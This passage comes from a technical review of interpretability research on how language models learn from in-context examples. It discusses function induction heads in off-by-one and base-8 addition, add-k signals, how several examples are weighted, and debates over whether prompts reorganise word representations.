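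Ye and colleagues also tested completeness, meaning whether the circuit and the full model respond in the same way when both lose the same heads. They found similar but not identical responses, and call the circuit "partially complete". Some of what is missing is due to the 2% threshold they chose to keep the number of heads manageable, which excluded many small contributions that can add up.

### The same mechanism in other models

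Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in three other models. Layers are again numbered from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Previous token heads | Function induction heads | Consolidation heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 42 | 8, in layers 29 to 38 | 6, in layers 25 to 39 | 4, in layers 40 and 41 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 32 | 5, in layers 21 to 24 | 3, in layers 23 and 26 | 7, in layers 28 to 31 |
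| Mistral-v0.1 (7B) | 32 | 3, in layer 29 | 7, in layers 30 and 31 | 2 weak candidates, in layer 31 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 32 | 7, in layers 27 to 30 | 6, in layers 29 to 31 | 3, in layers 30 and 31 |

Disabling the function induction heads returned all of these models to ordinary addition. The heads again contributed different parts of the rule. In Llama-3, for example, two of the three heads promote both x−1 and x+1, while the third promotes x+1 and sometimes x+2. In Llama-2, the heads' combined effect was closer to "add two" than to "add one". Ye and colleagues suggest that this model's heads aren't fully formed, which would fit its 6% accuracy.

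Learning to add doesn't automatically give a transformer this ability. Ye and colleagues trained small three-layer transformers on prompts with five examples, where half the prompts used ordinary sums and half used off-by-one sums. The models got about 50% right on each, so they had apparently not learned to tell from the examples which rule applied. When the training mixed ordinary sums with off-by-two sums, the models got only 16.0% of the ordinary sums and 10.6% of the off-by-two sums right, but 75.7% of off-by-one sums. They had mostly learned to output the number between the two answers. These were preliminary experiments with one small architecture, and a different mix of training data might have worked better.

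### Why these heads come so late

Function vector heads for other tasks are usually in earlier layers than function induction heads. In Llama-2, the six function induction heads that Ye and colleagues identified are in layers 29 to 31, while the ten strongest function vector heads from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* are in layers 9 to 16.

The order of the calculation is probably the reason. When a prompt pairs countries with capitals, a model has to identify the task before its later layers look up the capital. Similarly, in add-k, the model can't calculate 45+17 until the 17 reaches the answer position, and the add-k heads in Llama-3-8B-instruct are in layers 13 and 15. But "add one to the sum" applies to a number that the model has to calculate first. In Llama-3, the function induction heads are in layers 23 and 26, close to layer 24, where the logit lens begins to show the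 answer to a written sum among the top candidates.

Differences in method may contribute to the gap. Ye and colleagues began with heads that affect the output directly, which tend to be in late layers because early heads mostly act through later components. The function vector method measures a head's whole effect, including its effect through later components. The direct comparison also comes from Llama-2, which can hardly do the task. Disabling the ten function vector heads in off-by-one prompts would show whether they also contribute, perhaps by helping the model recognise that the prompt contains additions.

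### Other numbers, letters and multiple-choice answers

Ye and colleagues also disabled the six heads in Gemma-2 on other tasks that change a familiar answer, to test whether the heads are used for more than the rule "add one to a sum". Few real texts contain such sums, so heads used only for this rule would be of little interest.

The model again returned to the ordinary sum in off-by-two addition and in tasks that subtract one or two. The heads' output also changed with the rule. Head 13 in layer 25 mainly writes "add two" or "subtract two", and it contributes to the off-by-one tasks by suppressing the ordinary answer. Other heads suppress the ordinary answer regardless of the number to add.

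In a Caesar cipher, each letter is replaced by the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so with a shift of two, c becomes e. Disabling the six heads lowered accuracy on this shift to 36%. In shifted multiple-choice questions, the examples always give the letter after the right one, such as C when the answer is B, so the model must find the right answer and then give the next letter. Disabling the same six heads lowered accuracy on these questions to 12%. When Ye and colleagues also disabled the three weaker heads, accuracy fell to 0% on the cipher and nearly 0% on the questions. They suggest that these three heads may specialise in letters.

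The heads therefore work with answers whether the model gets them by adding numbers, reading a letter in the prompt or recalling history. This is good evidence that the two steps are separate. But the second step is always a small move along a familiar sequence of numbers or letters. The experiments don't show that the heads can carry any other kind of function, such as doubling the sum or reversing its digits. The range of moves is also limited, since Gemma-2 handled the cipher reasonably well only for shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. A shift of 13, known as ROT13, is common in online text, so the model may have learned it in training.

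### Base-8 addition

Arithmetic in another number base is an older test of whether models can depart from a familiar rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and other models of the time two-digit additions in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, with the base stated in the prompt and no examples. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in these bases as in base 10, but the models were consistently less accurate. To check whether the models had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked them for the number after a given one in the stated base.

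When the prompt doesn't state the base, a model has to infer the rule from examples and may infer one that is too simple. In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (Ye, Axmed and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote instructions for another model based on solved base-8 sums. It proposed adding 2 to the base-10 sum if both numbers are below 50, and 22 otherwise. This rule correctly gives 5+6=13 and 75+7=104, but it gives 98 for 60+16, which is 76 in both bases.

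The correct adjustment depends on the units digits. Base 8 has only the digits 0 to 7, so a column carries when it reaches 8. If u is the sum of the units digits and the left column doesn't carry, then

$$\text{base-8 result} = \text{ordinary result} + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u \le 7 \\ 2 & \text{if } u \ge 8 \end{cases}$$

Base-8 addition resembles off-by-two addition, but it adds the two only when the units add up to 8 or more. For 25+16, the units add up to 11, so the ordinary answer of 41 becomes 43. For 13+35, they add up to 8, so 48 becomes 50.

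In their study of function induction, Ye and colleagues gave Gemma-2 prompts with 32 base-8 examples and divided the queries into three cases of 100 prompts each. The table shows which digits of the ordinary sum the model changed.

| Case | Correct change | Neither digit | Units only | Left digit only | Both digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60+16=76 | neither | **93** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
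| 13+35=50 | both | 68 | 0 | 16 | **16** |
| 25+16=43 | units only | 83 | **14** | 0 | 0 |

The bold figures are the correct changes. The last row adds up to 97 in the paper. When Ye and colleagues disabled the function induction heads, the model left both digits unchanged in all 300 prompts, so the few adjustments it had made before depended on these heads.

The model mostly left the ordinary sum as it was, and in 7 prompts changed a sum that needed no change. In the second case, it got the left digit right 32 times but left the units digit unchanged in half of these, so for 13+35 it would have written 58 instead of 50. Gemma-2 outputs one digit at a time, so it has to apply the rule again for the second digit.

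Overall accuracy could make this result look much better than it is. If the units digits are random, about 56% of the problems need no adjustment, so a model that ignored the examples would still score about 56%. Based on the figures in the table, Gemma-2 would score about 59%, only about three points more.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can infer a simple change such as "add two" to some extent, but has trouble inferring when to apply it. This is plausible, though two other factors could contribute. More than half of randomly chosen base-8 examples have the same answer as ordinary addition, so the heads get fewer mismatches than they would from the same number of off-by-two examples. Gemma-2 also does worse at off-by-one addition with two-digit numbers than with single digits, even though the change applies to every sum. Giving the model 32 examples that all need the adjustment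 would help separate these explanations. If it then added two reliably to new two-digit sums, the condition or the mixture of examples would be the main obstacle. If it still left most sums unchanged, much of the problem would be applying the change to two-digit numbers.

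## How several examples are combined

More examples help with some arithmetic tasks but not others. Pythia-12B does not improve with a second solved sum, while Gemma-2 (9B) follows the off-by-one rule far more often after sixteen examples than after four. To explain these differences, we need to know what a model takes from each example and how it combines the results. The most detailed evidence for arithmetic comes from Hu and colleagues' add-k experiments.

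### The contribution of each token

An attention head's output at the last token is a sum, so researchers can split it into one part for each earlier token. For a head h and a prompt p,

$$h(p) = \sum_{t \in p} \alpha_t\, O_h V_h\, z_t$$

Here α is the attention weight, z is the residual stream at token t as it enters the head's layer, and the matrices O and V together correspond to the fixed matrix W_OV, which determines what the head copies. For each of the three add-k heads, Hu and colleagues isolate the information about k by keeping only the six directions in which the head encodes it.

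Take the prompt "5→22#61→78#45→", where k is 17. Suppose a head gives the 22 an attention weight of 0.3 and the 78 a weight of 0.4, and the rest goes to tokens without information about k. On the circle with period 10, 17 lies at 252 degrees, which has the coordinates (−0.31, −0.95). If both answer tokens supply this signal, the head writes

$$0.3\,(-0.31, -0.95) + 0.4\,(-0.31, -0.95) = (-0.22, -0.67)$$

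This still points to 252 degrees, so it indicates a last digit of 7. Now change the second example to 61→79, so that its k is 18, at 288 degrees:

$$0.3\,(-0.31, -0.95) + 0.4\,(0.31, -0.95) = (0.03, -0.67)$$

The result lies at about 273 degrees, or 7.6 steps of 36 degrees, between the two last digits. Conflicting examples can also cancel instead of averaging to a number in between. For example, 12 and 17 are opposite each other on this circle, so with equal weights the circle provides no information about the last digit.

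### Examples that disagree about k

When all the examples share one k, a signal for k = 17 at the third answer token could come from the third example or from the first two. Hu and colleagues therefore used mixed-k prompts, in which each example could have a different k. In Llama-3-8B-instruct, the attention weights and the amount of information about k peaked at the answer tokens. Hu and colleagues compared the signal from each answer token with the head's average output for every k from 1 to 30. In all three heads, the signal best matched the average output for k = y − x, where x and y come from that token's own example.

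So at each answer token, the model computes the difference between the two numbers before layer 13 or 15. Qwen-2.5-7B shows much the same pattern, but the best match is sometimes off by 10 or 20, perhaps again because it splits numbers into digits.

The plots show one random mixed-k prompt for each model, so we can't tell how often there are exceptions. They also don't show whether the signals affect the model's final answer. To test that, we could replace the state at one answer token with the state from an example with a different k, and check whether the final answer changes accordingly.

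### Do later examples correct earlier ones?

Hu and colleagues also describe a "self-correction mechanism", in which later examples suppress errors in the signals from earlier ones. As evidence, they measured how well the residual stream at each of the five answer tokens matched the head's average output for the right k. They then correlated these measurements between pairs of answer tokens, over 100 prompts with the same k.

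Five tokens form ten pairs, so there are ten correlations for each k. The table shows the sum of the negative correlations and the sum of the positive correlations, each averaged over all thirty values of k.

| Model | Head | Negative sum | Positive sum | Variance of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | (15,2) | −2.01 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | (15,1) | −1.95 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
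| Llama-3-8B-instruct | (13,6) | −0.76 | 0.28 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | (21,0) | −1.84 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | (21,5) | −0.64 | 0.50 | 4.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | (21,2) | −0.37 | 2.62 | 9.5 |

The last column is a calculation from the other two, and shows what the correlations would mean for the five signals added together. If each signal s has a variance of 1 and ρ is the correlation between two of them, then

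$$\mathrm{Var}(s_1 + \dots + s_5) = 5 + 2\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}$$

If the signals were independent, their total would have a variance of 5. For head (15,2), the correlations between the signals add up to −1.74, which lowers the variance to about 1.5, so the total would vary much less from prompt to prompt than the individual signals suggest. The sum of −1.74 can't be due to chance, since independent signals measured on 100 prompts would give sums of only about ±0.4.

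The two stronger heads in Llama-3.2-3B show the same pattern. In Qwen, only head (21,0) shows it, and it is also the only one of the three Qwen heads with a clear periodic code. The signals that head (21,2) reads mostly rise and fall together, which makes their total less stable.

The negative correlations also suggest that the model doesn't process the examples separately. The numbers in the first two examples are random, so their signals should be unrelated unless the state at the second answer depends on the first example.

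But this dependence needn't be a correction. Suppose the first signal always points to the right k but is stronger in some prompts than in others. If the model adds less signal for k at later answers when the first signal is strong, the correlation is negative even without any errors. The measurement can't distinguish this from correction, because if the right k is 17, a poor match can mean either a weak signal for 17 or a signal for 18. The second state might also respond to something else that affects the first signal, such as the size of the first example's numbers.

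Testing for correction requires causing an error. For example, one could replace the state at the first answer token with one that encodes 18 and see whether the signals from later examples shift in the opposite direction. Hu and colleagues don't report such a test. Their mixed-k prompts do contain conflicting examples, but each answer token still matches its own y − x best, so any correction there must be smaller than the signal.

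Interventions on another task revealed attention heads that counteract the latest example instead. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies models with three to four billion parameters that sort sentences into two classes with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". About two dozen heads lower the score of whichever label came last. Without these heads, the model's average preference for the right label nearly tripled, but the model became biased towards the most recent label. The heads therefore correct for the order of the examples rather than for mistakes in what the model learned from them.

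### Examples that depend on earlier examples

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a model needs to pass information between examples. They studied Gemma-2 2B on five non-arithmetic tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport.

To cut a connection between two positions, they replaced the information one position receives from the other with what it would receive in a prompt of random words. They kept only the connections from each example's input to its answer, and from the example answers and the query to the last token, so the model had to process each example separately and could combine them only at the last token. The model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the capitals and capitalisation tasks.

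With ten examples, restoring some of the connections between them, mostly between neighbouring ones, brought accuracy to at least 90% of normal on all five tasks. These connections act mainly in the lower half of the model, before the last token collects the results in the middle and upper layers. They carry much information about the type of input or answer, for instance that the answers are cities.

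The last token collects more specific information from the examples, namely the relation between input and answer, but the particular words don't matter. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced what it reads from the examples with states from false pairs such as "France→London", the model failed on four of the five tasks. States from pairs in other correct prompts worked as well as the originals. The add-k heads similarly read the difference between two numbers.

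Connections between examples matter more when some examples are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so this example could illustrate either forming the past tense or copying the word. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model still formed the past tense correctly 95% of the time. When the model had to process each example separately, its accuracy was 56%, compared with 93% on ordinary verbs.

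Bakalova and colleagues then replaced the states of the clear examples with the states they would have in a prompt with only clear examples. Accuracy dropped drastically, while similar replacements for the ambiguous examples had little effect. So the model represents a clear example differently when ambiguous ones surround it, and it depends on this difference to avoid copying.

Many base-8 addition examples are ambiguous in the same way, because they also fit ordinary addition. A smaller model succeeded on the past tense with an even larger share of ambiguous examples, so ambiguity alone is less likely to explain Gemma-2 (9B)'s failure on base 8. But the English past tense is far more familiar than base 8, and a model may need fewer clear examples to recognise a rule it has already learned.

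### The function vector as a weighted sum

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how much each example contributes to the function vector. Their ten tasks are also about words, such as capitals and translations, and include no arithmetic. They took the function vector from a single prompt instead of averaging over many. They also extracted a vector for each example by letting the last token read only that example and the query. Then they fitted

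$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

where v is the function vector of the whole prompt, v with the index i is the vector of one example and w is its weight. The weights depend on the example's position but are the same for all prompts of a task.

In Gemma-2-2B, the weighted sums closely matched the actual vectors, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). Adding the sums to prompts without examples also had most of the effect on accuracy that adding the actual vectors had. In a smaller test with 20 examples per prompt, on two tasks and two models, accuracy with the sums was still 82 to 112% of accuracy with the actual vectors.

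Although the attention formula is already a sum, it doesn't guarantee this result, because its weights depend on the whole prompt and change when a head can attend to only one example. When Wang and colleagues also rebuilt each vector from the examples of a different prompt, the cosine similarity was lower but still often 0.80 to 0.85. A large part of the match therefore comes from what all prompts for a task have in common, and the rest comes from the particular examples.

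The weights show how the model's treatment of an example depends on the others. Each prompt in the next table contains five examples, and for the past tense only the second and fourth are clear.

| Task | Weights if examples can't read each other | Weights in normal processing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country→capital | 0.16, 0.20, 0.21, 0.25, 0.31 | 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19, 0.18 |
| Present→past, partly ambiguous | 0.10, 0.21, 0.16, 0.32, 0.35 | 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50, −0.01 |

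When the model processes the examples separately, later ones tend to receive more weight, whether or not they are clear. In normal processing, the two clear verbs receive about 77% of the total weight, and the ambiguous verb at the end receives almost none. Similarly, in past-tense prompts with ten examples, three of them clear, the share of attention on the clear ones rose from 32% to 61%.

Wang and colleagues also separated the effects of where the heads attend and what they read. On ambiguous tasks, better-directed attention noticeably improved the function vector in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt design, while changes in what the heads read did so in only 56. This fits the finding that clear examples need different states when ambiguous ones are present, because these states also determine how much attention the examples receive.

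In add-k, every example is equally informative about k, so we would expect the heads to weight them more evenly. What a further example adds then depends on where its attention comes from. Gao and Gao found that each head in their classification task divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among the examples whose class matches the query. If the add-k heads also have a fixed budget, a second example doesn't make the signal stronger but can make it more accurate. With independent errors of equal size, the error of an average over n examples is

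$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ is the typical error of one example. Five examples would reduce the error to 45% of σ and ten to 32%. With correlations like those for head (15,2), five examples would already reduce it to about 25%. This would give diminishing returns from additional examples, but no one has measured the attention budget of the add-k heads.

### Creating a computation or strengthening one

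Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, argues that a model needs several examples because one example activates an existing computation too weakly, rather than because the examples gradually build up a new one. The task again involves no arithmetic. Each example has three arbitrary words, and the third repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). On ABA, Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten.

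Earlier research had found three groups of attention heads involved in this task. At the third word of each example, the first group detects which earlier word is being repeated. The second applies this pattern at the end of the prompt, and the third retrieves the word that fits. Wessel measured how much each head contributed after one, two, four and ten examples. In Gemma and Llama 3.1-8B, mostly the same heads had the largest effects at every count, and those effects grew with more examples, in one case eightfold. The ranking of heads changed more in Qwen 3-4B.

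These measurements include only prompts that the model answered correctly. After one example, Gemma answered only a small minority of prompts correctly on ABA, presumably those where the heads already worked well. This selection may make the heads look more alike across prompts than they are.

The patching experiments depend less on this selection. Wessel copied the outputs of all three groups from runs with ten examples into runs with one, which raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. With no examples in the prompt, copying the outputs of the second and third groups raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Copying the outputs of random heads didn't help in either case.

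But the two runs contained the same query words, so the copied outputs could include the answer itself. Wessel argues that copying the answer would have raised accuracy to 99%, as in the original runs. This isn't convincing, because a few heads might carry only part of the answer's signal. A better test copied only the second group's outputs, from prompts with the same pattern but entirely different words. The table shows the accuracy on ABA.

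| Model | Examples in the prompt | Unchanged (%) | Second group, different words (%) | All available groups, same query (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2-2B | 1 | 16.5 | 54.0 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0 | 1.0 | 23.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1 | 59.5 | 83.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0 | 2.5 | 38.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 1 | 27.0 | 56.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 44.0 |

The gains in the fourth column can't come from a copied answer, so the second group carries the pattern in a form that works with new words. However, the effect is much smaller than the headline figures, and it almost disappears in Qwen when the prompt has no examples.

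In Wessel's experiment, a function vector multiplied by 25 raised Gemma's accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. At its normal strength, the vector raised accuracy only to 2%. With the retrieval heads disabled, the amplified vector gave only 13%, so its effect depends on later heads that can already turn the pattern into an answer.

Examples don't change the model's weights, so they can only use mechanisms the model already has. The one-shot results support a more specific claim, that the same heads perform the same function after one example as after ten, and that with one example they mainly lack a strong enough signal. But without examples, there is no weak signal to strengthen. Two words alone don't indicate whether the first or the second should follow, and the same prompt produced either one depending on which pattern the copied outputs came from. The examples have to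 supply the pattern, even if the model can already apply it.

In add-k, similarly, the examples supply k and the model can already add it, as the results with a single amplified head showed. In off-by-one addition, the unusual examples also change what existing heads output.

None of these arithmetic studies tracks individual heads as the number of examples grows. The closest evidence is from Wessel's tests on letter sequences, where "a b c" becomes "a b d", since moving the last letter one place forward resembles adding one. Gemma 2-2B solved 89.0% of these after two examples and 99.8% after ten. For the rule that moves the first letter one place back, accuracy rose from 17.6% to 76.4%. The leading heads in the second and third groups were the same as for the word patterns, and the effect of the second group's leading head grew about fivefold between one and ten examples. However, Wessel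 didn't copy head outputs between runs for this task.

One could run the same experiment on off-by-one addition by copying the outputs of Gemma-2 (9B)'s six function induction heads from prompts with sixteen examples into prompts with four. If accuracy then rose from 33% to near 86%, the extra examples would mainly be strengthening these heads' signal. If accuracy stayed low, the extra examples would also have to change something elsewhere in the model.

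## When examples determine what the symbols mean

In off-by-one addition, the examples change what a model does with a sum, but the digit 3 still stands for three. Examples could also change how the model represents the operands. This should be easiest to see in a task whose operands have no meaning until the examples define them.

### Letters with temporary values

Todd and colleagues built such a task from finite groups. The prompt "dc=c, cl=p, jp=l, dp=", for instance, fits addition modulo 5, in which any result of 5 or more drops by 5. With d=0, c=1, l=2, p=3 and j=4, the full table is:

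| First letter | then d | then c | then l | then p | then j |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d | d | c | l | p | j |
| c | c | l | p | j | d |
| l | l | p | j | d | c |
| p | p | j | d | c | l |
| j | j | d | c | l | p |

Here "jp=l" means 4+3=7, which is 2 modulo 5. In the next sequence, p might stand for 0 and d for 4. Even within one sequence, more than one assignment of numbers fits the facts, because doubling every value modulo 5 (c=2, l=4, p=1, j=3) produces the same table. A model can therefore learn only how each letter combines with the others.

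The main model has four layers with eight attention heads each. It trained on sequences of 200 facts, with 16 letters and groups of 3 to 10 elements. After 200 facts, it could answer about 90% of queries by copying, because the same fact or its reversed version had already appeared. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested queries for which neither had appeared. The model was still almost always right once it had enough facts, though it needed more facts for larger groups. It did equally well on eight-element groups not seen in training.

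To find out how the model does this, they wrote five rules and built sequences that each rule could solve. The examples below use the table above. The query for the identity rule is "dp=". For the other rules, the query is "pl=" and the answer is d.

| Rule | Facts that settle the query | Correct after 5 facts (%) | After 50 (%) | After 200 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the same fact | pl=d | 100 | 100 | 100 |
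| Copy the reversed fact | lp=d | 92 | 98 | 99 |
| Recognise the identity | dc=c | 94 | 99 | 98 |
| Cancellation | dp=p, pc=j, pj=l, pp=c, cl=p | 57 | 97 | 76 |
| Associativity | cl=p, ll=j, cj=d | 65 | 60 | 40 |

Cancellation works like a sudoku, since each letter appears exactly once in every row and column of a group's table. The letters that have occurred together with p or l are d, c, l, p and j. The facts that begin with p already use j, l and c, and the fact with l in second place uses p:

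$$\{d,c,l,p,j\} \setminus \{j,l,c,p\} = \{d\}$$

Applying associativity instead means combining several facts. Since p = cl, we can rewrite pl as (cl)l, which equals c(ll). Substituting ll = j gives cj, which equals d. The model has learned this rule only partly. Accuracy on the last two rows is also lower after 200 facts than after 50, even though the extra facts don't make either rule less applicable.

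### Tests of the rules inside the model

Todd and colleagues traced the first four rules to the last layer's attention heads at the "=", where one head does most of the copying. When they transferred its output from a sequence that allows copying into one that doesn't, the probability of the copied letter rose by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. The head also copies reversed facts in groups where the order of the operands matters, such as the rotations and reflections of a square, even when this gives the wrong answer. In 97% of cases in these groups, the head still favoured the letter it attended to most, although the reversed fact gave the right answer in only about a third.

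For the identity rule, one head raises the logits of both letters in the query and the copying head lowers the logit of the identity, so the model answers with the other letter. To test this, the researchers took queries without an identity, such as "pl=", and shifted the attention output along the direction that separates identity queries from the rest. The model then answered with one of the query's two letters 99.2% of the time, but did not clearly favor either one. When the researchers also inserted a false fact that made the first letter look like the identity, such as "pc=c", the model answered with the second letter 96.1% of the time.

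For cancellation, the researchers trained a procedure to find two small parts of the attention output, one for the candidate letters and one for the eliminated letters. Exchanging the candidate part between two sequences produced the predicted new answer more than 99% of the time. Exchanging the part for eliminated letters worked about as well, but only after they excluded queries involving the identity. The training alone is unlikely to have forced these results, because the same procedure failed at most other places in the model. Two heads also attend to the answers that cancellation rules out and lower their logits.

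These rules are very different from the periodic codes that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for ordinary numbers. A model can store such a code in the embedding of the token 8, which has the same value in every text, but not in the embedding of p, whose value changes with each sequence. Todd and colleagues conclude that the task determines what kind of method a model learns.

However, these rules may explain less of the model's success than the paper suggests. Averaged over sequences of different lengths, the model solves 87.3% of the queries that copying can't answer. Identity recognition and cancellation could solve 67.8%, and associativity another 16.9%, which would leave only 2.6 points unexplained. But the model solves only about 60% of the sequences that require associativity, so the unexplained share is probably larger. Guessing among the letters that cancellation doesn't rule out could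 account for some of it.

After reading the first letter of a query, the model gives nearly equal logits to all the letters it has seen in the same group. The examples therefore do change the state at an operand in one respect, by adding information about which letters belong with it. Todd and colleagues don't report that this state encodes a value for the letter, such as a place on a circle. The parts of the calculation they can trace happen at the "=", as in most of the add-k and off-by-one results.

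### Orders imposed by a prompt

Pretraining gives tokens meanings that a prompt can contradict. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a new order for familiar sequences such as weekdays, months and clock hours, then asked which item comes a certain number of steps after another. The prompt states the order as a rule and contains no solved examples. Finding the day "two steps after Monday" resembles adding 2, but none of the tasks is a written sum.

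They compared the models' states for the seven days at the last prompt token, three quarters of the way through the layers, and checked whether the distances between them matched the new order or the usual one, with a correlation of 1 being a perfect match. In a second test, they replaced the state at the queried day's token with that of another day. If they replace Monday's state with Friday's, a model that follows the new order should name the day after Friday in that order. Guessing would succeed 14% of the time.

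| Model | Match with new order | Match with usual order | Replacement works, new order (%) | Replacement works, usual order (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 89 | 48 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 73 | 100 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 89 | 100 |
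| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 100 | 100 |

The last column comes from prompts with the ordinary weekday order. Both replacement columns use the layer where the replacement worked best. In the three models that reach 100% in both replacement columns, the replacement still worked nearly halfway through the layers, but in the smaller models it worked only in early layers.

David and Fomin conclude that only large models represent the new order cleanly. Gemma's weekday results fit this well, but Qwen-9B follows the new order less than Qwen-4B does. On months, Qwen-9B matches the new order clearly better than the old one (0.60 compared with 0.19). Llama-3.1-8B hardly represents the new weekday order (a match of 0.08), even though it is larger than the smallest Gemma models. So the model family and the concept matter as well as size.

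In the largest Gemma and Qwen models, the new order is hard to detect at the last token in the early and middle layers, but it is detectable through most of the upper layers. In Gemma-31B, the state at the day's own token still reflects the usual order, and the new order appears only towards the end of the sentence. The model therefore seems to keep its usual representation of Monday and to use the prompt's order when it prepares its answer.

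The replacement test fits this reading, since it shows that the model carries forward which day the question is about and then applies the order in the prompt. David and Fomin argue that the model computes the answer instead of looking it up, because the same replacement leads to different answers under different orders. This rules out a fixed table in the weights, but the model could still look up the next day in the prompt's list, and its accuracy suggests that it does. Without written reasoning, Gemma-31B was always right about single steps but averaged only 57% over questions with one to six steps. When it wrote out each step, it reached 100%.

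### The dispute over word representations

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, make the stronger claim that examples can reorganise the representations of the words themselves. They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk across it, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model gradually learned to continue with valid neighbours. They then averaged its states for each word in a late layer and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. The words formed the grid in this plot.

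The distances between neighbours reached their minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict the next word. They also compared the model's accuracy with the accuracy that simple copying would produce if it succeeded as soon as a word had appeared once or twice before. The two didn't match, but this rules out only a model that copies perfectly from the start.

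In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) reproduced the grid and proposed a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, an induction head can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears, and this is always a valid step. Arditi tested this explanation by setting the outputs of selected heads to zero in the same Llama model.

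| Heads disabled | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| 32 strongest previous token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Accuracy here is the total probability the model gives to all valid next words, so guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.20. Disabling the induction heads leaves the grid in place but removes most of the model's ability to predict valid next words, so the grid isn't enough for the task. The grid could still contribute, because disabling the previous token heads damages both the grid and that ability.

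Arditi also explains where the grid could come from. Previous token heads add information about the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's vector e with N neighbours becomes roughly

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\ \text{next to}\ i} e_j$$

After this step, the vectors for "apple" and its neighbour "bird" both contain parts of "apple" and "bird", while the vectors for distant words share no parts. Applying the formula once to 16 random vectors produced a grid. The formula leaves out most of what a real attention head does, and it doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk even though previous token heads are active from the beginning.

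*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li et al., 2026) offers some evidence against pure copying. On a 6×6 grid, the model learned to predict five-word walks it hadn't seen before. Hosseini, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it uses a learned map. But a new walk can consist of steps the model has already seen. The grid has only 120 possible steps, counting both directions, and a walk of 1,024 words includes each one eight or nine times on average. Unless the tested steps were also new, an induction head could predict them.

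A model with a usable map should also be able to use it for other questions. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B. After a random walk, the prompt gave solved examples of a rule such as "move two places down", which is like add-k with positions instead of numbers. Accuracy was about 40% on a 4×4 grid and lower in most other settings. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the low accuracy. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert".

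Familiar meanings also persist in these experiments. When Park and colleagues linked the weekdays in a new circle, the usual week still dominated the model's representations, and the new circle appeared only in weaker directions. David and Fomin attribute their different result to stating the order as a rule and reading the representations at the last token. The choice of model may matter just as much. Park and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, which hardly represented the new order in David and Fomin's test.

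### Operands in ordinary sums

All the arithmetic results in this section come from small models trained for a single task, while the studies of pretrained models used linked or ordered words. Neither group of studies compares how a model internally represents the operands of the same ordinary sum with and without examples.

Polyakov and colleagues come closest, since their patching had effects at the query's plus signs in Llama-3.1-8B. But they measured these effects as changes in the answer's logits, which could come from either a new representation of 6 or a signal that a calculation should follow. In Pythia-12B, the function vector works at the answer position, which suggests that the model doesn't need different operands, at least for problems in numerals.

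A direct test would be to fit the periodic code to the model's representations of the operands in "6+6+3=", with and without "1+3+4=8." in front, and then swap only the fitted parts between the two prompts. If the example helps by making the representations of the numbers clearer, the fitted parts from the prompt with the example should improve the answers to the prompt without it. If the code is the same in both prompts or the swap has no effect, the example must be helping in some other way.
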